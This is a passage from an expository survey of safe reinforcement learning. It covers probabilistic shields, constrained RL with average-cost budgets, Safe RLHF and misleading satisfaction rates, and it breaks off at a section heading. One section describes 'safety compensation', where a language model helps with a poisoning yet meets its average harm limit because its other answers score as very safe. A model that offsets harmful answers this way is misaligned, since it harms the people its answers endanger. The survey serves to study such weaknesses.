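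A positive average reward is weak evidence of safety. If reaching the goal earns 1 and falling into a hole earns −1, an agent that reaches the goal in 60% of runs and falls into a hole in the other 40% still averages 0.2. Comparing shielded with unshielded learning is more informative. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the worst 1% of shielded training runs produced better agents than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

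*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to an agent that learns while it acts. Its shield allows an action if the action's minimum risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield falls back to allowing every action whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the safest. The method updates the estimated probabilities and the shield after every 1,000 episodes. Before the first update, almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield mainly uses the fallback. In most environments, it uses the fallback much less after one or two updates.

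Brorholt and colleagues calculated from the true model how likely each trained agent was to have an unsafe episode. Without a shield, this probability was 40.1% in one environment and 99.2% in another. With the shield, it was 0% and 3.9% in those environments, and 3.6% and 4.5% in two others. In the fifth, where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, it was 8.3% with the shield, above the 5% threshold. The shield kept relying on the fallback rule in this environment, because learning the other aircraft's behaviour takes more data.

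The results also depended on how often the shield was updated. The average probability of an unsafe episode exceeded 5% in nine of the 25 combinations of five update intervals and five environments.

Pessimistic estimates can make the closest-to-safest rule less safe. An agent has narrow intervals for a route it has used many times, so that route looks safer than one it has rarely tried, even if the rarely tried route is safer. The shield then keeps the agent on the familiar route. Brorholt and colleagues observed this with the aircraft. Partly for this reason, they let the agent take a random action that the shield does not check in 5% of training steps.

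### How risk accumulates

A shield that always meets its absolute threshold can still permit a high overall risk. If each step has a 1% chance of harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harm in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total at 5%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.05%.

Risk can still accumulate when a shield calculates the minimum risk over the whole future. Suppose a robot can either wait, which is safe, or cross a road, which carries a 1% risk of being hit and leads to another identical road. The minimum risk of crossing is 1%, because the calculation assumes that the robot will then wait forever. A shield with a 5% threshold therefore allows the crossing. At the next road, it repeats the calculation without counting the risk already taken and allows the robot to cross again. After 100 roads, the robot has had a 63% chance of being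 hit, although no single decision exceeded the threshold.

Galesloot and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues both state that their shields ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable. Brorholt and colleagues also limit how many steps ahead the shield checks, so it can miss later risks. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

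In another environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The share of unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% with a six-step lookahead to 13.2% with 50 steps, 4.0% with 100 and 1.5% with 200. The average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2 over the same range. All these shields had the same 5% threshold, so the threshold alone is a poor predictor of how safe the agent will be.

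Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that relative shields have the same weakness. In their example, a machine passes through three stages. At each of the first two it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk, and the third carries an unavoidable 10% risk, so the lowest achievable total is 10%. Suppose a relative shield blocks any action that more than doubles the lowest available risk. It allows the risky action at the first stage, which raises the minimum total to 19%, and allows the one at the second stage for the same reason. Taking both brings the total to 27.1%, nearly three times the original minimum, and further stages would raise it more.

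They also prove that for any overall limit and any relative factor, both strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which the shield allows an action that makes the limit impossible to keep. For the same values, there is another model in which the shield blocks a harmless choice, even though nothing the machine could do would break the limit.

### Why no shield can have both properties

Heck and colleagues ask whether a better design could enforce an overall limit, such as a 5% chance of harm measured from the start of a run. They define two properties of an ideal shield. The definitions refer to a *policy*, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions in every situation it might meet.

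- *Safety*: whatever policy the agent uses, the shielded system keeps its total probability of harm within the limit.
- *Permissiveness*: if a policy already keeps within the limit, the shield never changes any of its actions.

A classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield has both properties.

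The proof uses a single random branch. Imagine a robot that enters either the left or the right corridor, each with probability 0.5. Both corridors offer a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The limit on the total probability of a crash is 50%. Three policies matter here:

| Policy | Left corridor | Right corridor | Probability of a crash | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
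| A | shortcut | safe route | 50% | yes |
| B | safe route | shortcut | 50% | yes |
| C | shortcut | shortcut | 100% | no |

Now suppose the robot is in the left corridor and proposes the shortcut.

1. The shield cannot tell whether the robot is following policy A or policy C, because both propose the same action here.
2. If it blocks the shortcut, it interferes with policy A, which is within the limit. The shield is then not permissive.
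3. If it allows the shortcut, it must block the shortcut in the right corridor, since otherwise policy C would crash every time.
4. But blocking the shortcut on the right interferes with policy B, which is also within the limit. The shield is again not permissive.

The same argument works for other limits if a random step comes first. With a limit of 1%, for instance, the random step could send the robot to the corridors in only 2% of runs.

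An agent's probability of causing harm depends on everything it might do, but a shield has access only to what the agent does in the current run. A developer who could examine the complete policy in advance could distinguish A from C. However, that would verify only one policy, and shields are appealing because they work with any policy, including one that is still learning. The theorem therefore means that a shield with an overall limit must sometimes block an agent that was already safe, though it does not rule out safe systems.

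### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues then design shields that give up part of one property. Their *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in every situation that did not occur. It starts with a budget equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. Each choice reduces this budget in proportion to how much it raises the minimum risk and how likely the agent was to reach that point. When a choice would exceed the budget, the shield substitutes the safest action.

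In the three-stage example with a limit of 20%, the budget is 10 percentage points. Taking the first risk uses 9 points, and the second would use another 8.1, so the shield blocks it and the total risk is 19%, within the limit. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can fail when a run can branch. In the corridor example, either shortcut alone uses exactly the 50 available points, so the shield allows the shortcut in both corridors, and policy C crashes every time.

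The *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous behaviour in every situation that did not occur. It permits risky choices only after the agent's safer choices have brought the worst possible total within the limit. In the three-stage example, the worst total is 27.1%, so the agent first has to lower it by 7.1 points. An agent that chooses between the risky and the safe action by coin toss at the first stage lowers it by only about 4 points, so the pessimistic shield imposes the safe action. The optimistic shield would allow the coin toss. The pessimistic shield always enforces the limit, but it blocks many safe policies. In the corridors, it forbids both shortcuts.

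A *saturated shield* also always keeps to the limit, but allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. In the corridor example, one saturated shield allows the shortcut on the left and never on the right, and another does the opposite. A third allows each shortcut with a probability of up to one half. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many of them and none permits everything that the others do, so the designer has to choose where the machine may take its permitted risk.

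They build such shields gradually from records of what an agent has tried to do:

1. The shield begins by allowing only the safest actions.
2. The program takes one recorded situation and the choice that the agent proposed there.
3. It calculates the total risk of the most dangerous policy that the shield would permit if it also allowed this choice.
4. If this risk is within the limit, the shield allows the choice from then on. Otherwise it keeps blocking it.

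The order of the records matters, because an unimportant choice that comes early can use up risk that a more useful one needs. The program can also update the shield during use, but only between episodes. If it updated the shield during an episode, it would allow the left shortcut after a run through the left corridor and the right shortcut after a run through the right corridor. Each update would look safe, but the shield would let policy C through unchanged.

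An overall limit also makes infeasibility less of a problem. Suppose the machine happens to reach a state where even the safest action has a 50% risk. A shield with an absolute threshold of 5% has no action to allow there. A saturated shield takes the safest action, and its guarantee still holds because the initial calculation already included the chance of reaching this state. The limit is infeasible only if it is lower than the smallest risk achievable from the start, and Heck and colleagues assume that it is not.

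### Results in simulation

Heck and colleagues compared these shields in four simulated environments, with three agents and three limits in each. The table gives the results for an agent that ignores safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell shows the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The "additive" shield is a relative shield that allows a fixed amount of risk above the lowest available. The "constructed" shield is the one built from records.

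| Environment | Harm without a shield | Classical | Additive | Optimistic | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 100% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 16.5%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 24.2%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 58.6%, 97% | 20.0%, 74% |

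The constructed shield always stayed within the limit, as the theory requires, and in most of these cases allowed far more actions than the classical shield. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly what the classical one did, so its weaker guarantee brought no practical benefit. The optimistic shield exceeded the limit in both drone environments. Its measured risk of 16.5% in power management is probably too low, because it allowed practically every action of an agent whose risk without a shield was 47.9%. Heck and colleagues measured the optimistic shield in simulated episodes of 50 steps, which would miss any later harm.

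The additive shield broke the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and limit. It often behaved either like a classical shield or like no shield at all. In the large drone environment, though, it allowed less harm and blocked fewer actions than the constructed shield. A designer who can test a relative shield thoroughly may therefore prefer it in some cases, but has no guarantee before testing.

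The constructed shields required a moderate amount of computation. The version that updates between episodes was slowest in the small drone environment, where it checked about 700 actions a second with 50-step episodes and about 300 with 200-step episodes. Most of the shields built from records approached their final level of permissiveness after about 40,000 recorded steps. But when the agent chose its actions at random in the small drone environment, a million steps brought no improvement over the classical shield at any of the three limits.

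The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows every transition probability exactly, an assumption that Galesloot and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues set out to avoid. If the real probability of slipping is twice the modelled one, the total risk can exceed the limit even if the shield calculates correctly. The limit also applies only to a single run, averaged over everything that might happen in it. A machine with a 5% limit per run can have a 64% chance of causing harm at least once over 20 independent runs.

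## Safety as a penalty or an average

Even a shield that tolerates some risk blocks actions that exceed its threshold, but many training methods don't block any actions. They teach a system to keep its average harm below a limit, and a system can meet that limit while regularly doing what the designer wanted to prevent.

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Constrained reinforcement learning* adds a second score, the cost, which rises when the agent does something unsafe. A common choice is a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 for every other step. Training then looks for a policy that solves

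maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ B,

where B is the limit, often called the cost budget. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen in an episode. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing training methods, call this the most widely adopted approach in the field.

### A penalty weight adjusted during training

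The usual algorithm turns the limit into a penalty. The agent maximises reward minus ν times cost, where ν is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm changes ν by

α × (average cost − B),

where α is a small step size, and never lets ν fall below zero. With B = 25 and α = 0.01, an average cost of 65 raises ν by 0.4, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. If this process settles, the average cost is either at the limit or below it with ν at zero.

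In a safety filter, the multiplier differs from state to state. Here a single multiplier, ν, applies to every state in every episode, so it acts as a penalty for each unsafe step. The agent does better by taking an unsafe step whenever that step brings more than ν in extra reward. If no policy can meet the limit, ν keeps rising and the agent focuses increasingly on reducing unsafe steps, but training still ends with a policy that breaks the limit.

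Adjusting the penalty weight during training works better than guessing a fixed one, but the adjustments lag behind the agent. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested both approaches on a simulated four-legged robot, which was rewarded for running in a circle wider than its permitted area. With a fixed weight of 1, the robot ignored the boundary and far exceeded its limit on violations. With a fixed weight of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. With an adjustable weight, it roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and its violations jumped before the weight could catch up. Starting with a very high adjustable weight kept a simpler robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward.

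### A budget of 25 unsafe steps

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25 unsafe steps. Each policy in the table averages exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode.

| What the policy does | Episodes with no unsafe step | Episodes over 25 | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 0% | 0% | 25 |
| 50 unsafe steps in half of all episodes | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 250 unsafe steps in one episode in 10 | 90% | 10% | 250 |
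| 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode in 40 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 1,000 |

The constraint treats all four policies as equally safe. The first enters unsafe states in every episode, while the last usually avoids them completely but sometimes spends an entire episode in them.

Limiting the average to 25 unsafe steps per episode also limits how common very bad episodes can be. At most one in ten can have 250 or more unsafe steps, because any more would push the average above 25. But every episode can have up to 25 unsafe steps without exceeding the limit. If a crash counts as one unsafe step and ends the episode, a policy that crashes every time averages one unsafe step per episode, far below the limit.

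The figure of 25 is still a common default. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it with 1,000-step episodes on ten tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark for safe robot learning. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it in every Safety Gymnasium environment it tests. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. *OmniPiano* (2026), in which robot hands learn to play the piano, instead tests limits from 4.32 to 144 on the power the actuators use.

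A budget of 25 does not always mean 25 unsafe steps. In some of the tasks that Tomilin and colleagues designed, the cost grows with how far the robot intrudes into a hazard or rises above a permitted height. Much of the theory also discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an unsafe step halfway through a 1,000-step episode counts for less than 1% of one at the start. Tomilin and colleagues discount costs when they define their limit but not when they test against it, so late violations count in full in their tests.

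### When the update itself is infeasible

Achiam and colleagues wanted policies to respect the limit throughout training, not only at the end. At each update, their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, because the estimates are reliable only near the old one.

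This problem can be infeasible. Suppose the limit is 25, the current policy has an average cost of 60, and the largest permitted change would lower that by about 10, so no permitted policy meets the limit. CPO then takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. If each such step lowers the cost by 10, it goes from 60 to 50, 40 and 30, all of which exceed the limit. From 30 the policy can reach 20, so the normal problem has a solution again and CPO resumes maximizing reward.

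The paper proves a bound on the cost after an update, but only for updates that solve the normal problem. The cost-reducing step has no such bound. Even for a normal update, the bound is the limit plus

√(2s) × g × A / (1 − g)²,

where s is the largest permitted change in the policy, g is the discount factor, and A measures how much the new policy's choice of action can alter future cost in the worst state. With s = 0.01 and g = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400 × A. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if A is below about 0.07. The program that Achiam and colleagues ran also solves the problem approximately, from sampled episodes. They recommend a safety factor for this reason, and in most of their tests they add to the cost a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

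CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in the original experiments, but it did worse in later tests. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) cites a benchmark study in which CPO failed to satisfy its constraints, and attributes such failures partly to inaccurate cost estimates. In *OmniPiano*, CPO and another algorithm finished training with average costs above the strictest limit, 4.32.

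Several later methods changed the recovery step. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* tries to bring the policy back within the limit while losing as little reward as possible, and adds a margin so that training doesn't keep switching between recovery and normal updates. *ACPO* (2023) also takes reward into account during recovery. CRPO replaces the combined problem with alternating updates that improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduce cost when it is not.

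Tomilin and colleagues compared some of these methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, using a standard algorithm, PPO, as the baseline.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Tests with average cost below 25 | Tests with the highest reward among safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO with cost subtracted | fixed penalty | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusted multiplier | 96% | 2 of 24 |
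| CRPO | alternates between reward and cost | 58% | 3 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | limits each update, as CPO does | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| P3O | raises the penalty while the limit is broken | 71% | 8 of 24 |

The adjusted multiplier stayed within the limit most reliably but seldom earned the most reward. All of these percentages are based on averages over episodes. In one episode shown in the paper, a robot that ignored cost reached 33 goals, while a robot trained with CRPO reached 31 and avoided most, but not all, of the hazards the first robot drove through.

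### Training for safety and enforcing it

A designer can also add a barrier function to the reward, so that the agent loses points during training whenever it violates the barrier inequality. Kim compared this with a filter that uses a barrier at run time. In simulation, a robot that moves exactly as commanded had to cross a crowd of up to 20 moving obstacles. Kim trained one policy with an ordinary reward and another with the barrier penalty added, then tested both with and without the filter. The table shows the share of 500 test episodes with 20 obstacles that ended in a collision.

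| Training | No filter at run time | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Barrier penalty in the reward | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The policy trained with the barrier penalty had 19 fewer collisions in 500 episodes than the ordinary policy. Two equally safe policies would differ by that much about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that the penalty helped. Because only one policy of each kind was trained, the difference may also reflect luck in training. Adding the filter to the ordinary policy reduced collisions by 43, which is much too large a difference to be chance. With the filter, the two policies differed by only five collisions.

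The policy trained with the penalty can still choose any unsafe action, so it is only "safety-informed", in Kim's term. The filter blocks actions that violate the barrier inequality, so a proof of safety is at least possible.

The remaining collisions show that that proof was missing here too. Kim suggests that the constraints for several moving obstacles may have conflicted because the robot's speed was limited, and that the tenth of a second between commands may have contributed. A penalty in training can help keep the robot out of situations where no action passes the filter, but it cannot replace the filter.

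### Averaging harm over prompts

Developers of language models use the same mathematics. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced a constrained version, Safe RLHF, which adds a separate cost model trained on judgements of harmfulness. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones. The language model then learns to maximise average helpfulness while keeping its average score from the cost model at or below a limit, usually zero.

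Negative scores make a limit on average cost a weaker guarantee than it is for robots. If costs are never negative, an average of zero means that every cost is zero. But suppose costs can be negative, and a model receives nine ordinary requests and one request for help with a poisoning. The model could help with the poisoning and still average zero if its other nine answers were scored as very safe.

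| Model | Cost of each ordinary answer | Cost of the poisoning answer | Average cost | Average counting only positive costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the poisoning | −5 | +40 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Also helps, with blander ordinary answers | −10 | +40 | −5 | 4 |
| Refuses to help | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

All three models meet a limit of zero, and the second and third have the same average. Making harmless answers blander improved the average as much as refusing to help a poisoner did.

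*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". The paper demonstrates it with a language model whose average cost was already below zero although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer, because it already met the limit and the algorithm could optimize for helpfulness.

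### Limits on each prompt and on the worst answers

Peng and colleagues propose replacing each negative cost with zero before averaging, as in the last column of the table. The new average is zero only if every answer is harmless, so nothing can offset a harmful one. During training, the algorithm sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It improves only the helpfulness of the safe answers, and penalises the unsafe ones with a weight that rises as long as any remain.

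They tested this on two language models, and used the cost model to judge the answers.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B, limit on each prompt | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama3.2-3B, limit on each prompt | −12.43 | 91.46% |

The third row shows compensation most clearly, since almost a quarter of the answers were unsafe even though the average was well below zero. The new method did better on both models but still produced some unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues prove that their penalty form is equivalent to a strict limit on every prompt if the weight can grow without bound, but their program caps it. The cost model also scores answers too leniently when they come from models trained against it. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 72% of the improved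 Alpaca model's answers as safe, against 51% under Safe RLHF.

A second group of methods also limits average cost but accounts for uncertainty in measuring it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) set aside some prompts for a final test. They use these prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the trained model's average cost, and the algorithm returns the model only if this bound is within the limit. This keeps the probability of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit at or below a value the developer chooses, such as 10%.

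In 30 trials at the 10% setting, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it, because 30 trials without a failure are just enough to suggest a true failure rate below about 10%. In one trial at each of five increasingly strict limits, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF failed the two strictest. The guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, and the paper notes that people who rephrase requests to evade detection would undermine it. The guarantee also applies only to an average, so the first model in the poisoning example could pass the test with complete statistical confidence.

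*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The method compares a model's costs with those of a reference model at each percentile, and ideally the new model's cost would be lower at every one. A developer can also give more weight to the worst answers. With all the weight on the worst part of the distribution, 97% of answers were safe, compared with 93% under Safe RLHF, even though the average cost was higher.

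The other weightings gave mixed results. Equal weights produced 92% safe answers, and putting nearly all the weight on a single percentile produced 88%, with large differences between training runs. On HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts outside the training data, the version that focused on the worst answers did not clearly improve on Safe RLHF. An independent AI judge rated it better in 29% of comparisons, worse in 25% and tied in the rest.

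The program's constraint is also looser than the ideal. It adds up the improvements over the reference model across percentiles and requires the total to reach a set amount, without subtracting the losses at percentiles that got worse. With equal weights, a model could in principle meet it by making its mildest answers milder while its worst answers became more harmful. The paper's theorem on reducing risk gives its full guarantee only if no percentile gets worse, which the training encourages but does not ensure.

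A "certifiable" safety guarantee can also apply to an average. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the adjusted multiplier with a fixed linear penalty on any average cost above the limit. They prove that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. If R is 10, a weight of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. They chose a moderate weight by experiment, without using R, so the theorem does not establish how far their trained model exceeds the limit.

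The trained model still performed much better than Safe RLHF on 120 prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers. The cost model that Pandit and colleagues had trained classified 106 of its answers as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. Human judges found it less harmful in 677 of 1,172 comparisons and more harmful in 455. Because the new method changed both the cost model and the penalty, these results do not show how much the penalty contributed. The 14 unsafe answers are compatible with the certificate, which allows harmful answers as long as enough others are safe.

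*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against harm while the model writes. Like a penalty in training, this makes a harmful answer less likely without forbidding it.

### The case for averages

Averages are practical to train on because a program can estimate them, and the direction in which to change the policy, from a modest sample of episodes or answers. A limit on the single worst case depends on rare events that the sample may not contain. Pandit and colleagues defend their choice on these grounds, arguing that a limit on every possible answer would make training brittle. Peng and colleagues, who favour a limit on every prompt, concede that finding a model that fully meets it is extremely hard and may be impossible.

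Averages also work for constraints that no existing filter can encode. A barrier function needs a formula for the margin and a model of how each action changes it. Engineers can write these down for the distance to a wall, but not for whether a paragraph is insulting or would help someone commit fraud. People can recognise such text, and a cost model trained on their judgements is enough to define an average. Without an average limit, these harms would often have no explicit limit.

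For some harms, the average is the right quantity to limit. Energy use, motor wear and pollution add up, and it matters little which episode they came from. Suppose each of 10,000 delivery robots emits an average of 25 grams of a pollutant a day, with a standard deviation of 50 grams. If the robots vary independently, the fleet's daily total averages 250 kg with a standard deviation of only 5 kg, so a limit on the average is nearly as good as a hard limit on the total. A limit on the average also suits the actuator power in *OmniPiano*, unless a single surge is enough to burn out a motor.

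The argument fails for harms that cannot offset one another. A pedestrian injured by a robot gains nothing from the robot's unusually careful driving elsewhere. If a designer must use an average for such a harm, the cost should at least never be negative, so that good behaviour cannot cancel bad, and the limit should be close to zero. If each episode with a collision has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.001 permits collisions in at most one episode in a thousand on average. This limits the probability of a collision during an episode, which is much easier to interpret than a budget of 25.

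## What a satisfaction rate measures

Developers who relax a constraint usually support the result with a percentage, such as 99.9% constraint satisfaction. This *satisfaction rate* is the share of steps, episodes or problems in which the evaluators counted the constraint as met:

rate = (units in which every scored margin stayed at or above −τ) ÷ (all units counted).

The evaluators choose the tolerance τ, the largest violation they ignore. They also decide what counts as a unit, which constraints to score, whether a step with slack counts as satisfied, and how to treat runs where the solver found no solution.

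An invented example shows how much these decisions matter. A delivery robot makes 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, with these results:

- In 900 runs, the filter used no slack and the robot stayed within its limit.
- In 50 runs, the filter used slack for a few steps, but the robot still stayed within its limit.
- In 30 runs, the robot crossed the limit for 20 steps. In 20 of these runs it went less than 2 cm too far.
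- In 20 runs, the solver failed and the program aborted the run.

| What the evaluators count | Rate |
|---|---|
| Steps within the limit, leaving out aborted runs | 99.94% |
| Runs with no violation of 2 cm or more, leaving out aborted runs | 99.0% |
| Runs with no violation, leaving out aborted runs | 96.9% |
| Runs with no violation, counting aborted runs as failures | 95.0% |
| Runs with no violation and no slack, counting aborted runs as failures | 90.0% |

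All five rates are correct. The safety theorem requires a solution with zero slack at every step, so it covers at most the 90% of runs in the last row.

### Steps, episodes and other units

If a constraint holds on 99.9% of steps, an episode of 1,000 steps contains one violation on average. If violations are independent, the chance that an episode has none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice violations tend to cluster, because a robot that has crossed a limit needs time to get back. At the same 99.9% rate, the share of episodes without a violation can range from zero, if each episode has exactly one, to 99.9%, if the violations are concentrated in as few episodes as possible.

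| Steps per episode | Fewest clean episodes possible | Clean episodes if violations are independent | Most clean episodes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.005% | 99.9% |

The step rate is especially misleading when a crash ends the episode. A robot that crashes on the 1,000th step of every episode still satisfies its constraint on 99.9% of steps. If the simulation used time steps a tenth as long, the rate would rise to 99.99% with just as many crashes.

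*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports violation rates per step and per episode for simulated robots. In one task, a cart has to balance a pole while following a moving target. Kushwaha and Biron trained policies for this task using soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with an adjusted penalty weight. These policies broke a constraint on 0.3% of steps but in 9.6% of episodes. If all episodes were equally long, the policies broke a constraint on about 3% of the steps in an unsafe episode, on average.

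The difference was larger for two simulated running robots that Kushwaha and Biron trained with a speed limit and a safety filter. One of them, Walker, exceeded the limit on 2.4% of steps, but 79.7% of its episodes in a separate test were unsafe. Switching off the filter in that test raised the share only to 80.0%, so by this measure the filter had almost no effect. The other robot, HalfCheetah, exceeded the limit on 0.0% of steps, but 28.0% of its episodes were unsafe. These figures are compatible because one unsafe step in 28% of 1,000-step episodes would be 0.028% of all steps, which rounds to 0.0%.

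An evaluator can also measure how long a constraint is violated. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that learns about disturbances such as wind while the robot is moving, and reports the share of the run during which the margin h was negative, averaged over 10 trials. In the main simulation, the robot's assigned route is a circle of radius 2 m that lies entirely inside a forbidden sphere of radius 3 m, so the robot can stay safe only if the filter keeps overriding the route.

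One of the controllers Pan and colleagues used for comparison spent 91.8% of the time inside the sphere. Another, facing a disturbance that changed over time, spent 44.3% of the time inside. But they also report the lowest value of h, and converting it to a distance reverses the ranking. The first controller went at most about 3 mm too far, while the second went about 25 cm too far. With a tolerance of 1 cm, the first controller's 91.8% would probably have fallen to almost nothing. A few millimetres may be harmless if the boundary includes a buffer, but 25 cm may not be.

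A robot can also have a perfect satisfaction rate after it has stopped doing its task. In a simulation with several obstacles, one comparison controller had no violations because it became unstable and the robot flew away. The robot's average distance from the obstacles was 4.9 billion metres.

A satisfaction rate can even measure the share of a safety boundary that has been certified. In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) studied neural networks that steer a car along a path. For each network, they trained a second network as the barrier function h, then checked the barrier condition region by region along the boundary, where h = 0. They certified 99% of the boundary for a simple model of a car, 86% for a model with inertia and sideways slip, and 91% for a car in the racing simulator TORCS.

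The 99% is the share of the safe set's boundary that was certified, not the probability that the car stays safe. The car cannot cross the certified part of the boundary, but it may cross the rest. It could leave the safe set on every lap if a fast, sharp corner always takes it to the uncertified 1%. But an uncertified region may still be safe, because the check may have been too coarse to prove it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their relaxed condition "no longer implies safety in the standard sense". They use the locations of the uncertified regions, which the percentage doesn't give, to warn a human driver before the car can reach one.

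Different measures of safety can rank the same methods differently. Tayal and colleagues report both the percentage of safe episodes and the volume of the safe set for each method they tested on a vehicle avoiding an obstacle. One earlier method had more safe episodes than another (95.78% versus 93.56%) but a slightly smaller safe set volume (90.14% versus 90.94%). Their own method ranked first on both measures.

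### Feasible problems and collisions

Some evaluations count how often the solver found an action that satisfied the constraint. This measures feasibility, but a robot can collide even if every problem it solves is feasible. Kim recorded collisions and infeasibility separately for a simulated robot with inertia and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s². In 100 random trials per setting, the robot had to cross a 10-metre square containing ten round obstacles.

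One of the filters used a naive constraint, which required only that the robot's predicted position two time steps ahead be clear of obstacles. Kim tested it with five top speeds from 1 to 5 m/s. The problem never became infeasible, so an evaluator who looked only at the solver's record would have reported 100% satisfaction, but the robot collided in 87% to 93% of trials. Two time steps lasted 0.02 seconds, and a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.2 seconds to stop, so by the time the constraint had any effect, the robot was too close to the obstacle to stop in time.

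The other filter used a high-order CBF with a margin based on the distance to the obstacle. The table shows some results for different values of γ.

| γ | Top speed | Trials with a collision | Trials with an infeasible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 to 5 m/s | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 m/s | 31% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 m/s | 60% | 8% |
| 5 | 2 m/s | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 3 m/s | 82% | 2% |

With γ = 5 and a top speed of 2 m/s, the filter had a solution throughout 99% of trials, but the robot collided in 80%. The setting with the highest infeasibility rate, 8%, had fewer collisions, so the infeasibility rate is not a reliable way to compare two filters.

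A satisfaction rate has to include infeasible runs. If 97 of 100 runs are clean and the other three become infeasible and end in a crash, excluding those three as solver errors raises the rate from 97% to 100%. Such exclusions usually bias the rate, because a problem is most likely to become infeasible in the difficult states the filter is meant to handle. Kurtz and Davydov, for example, left out samples that ended in numerical errors when they reported an average violation of zero. Timeouts raise the same issue because, as Chang and colleagues noted, solvers often report them as infeasible problems.

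### The Koopman filter and its two conditions

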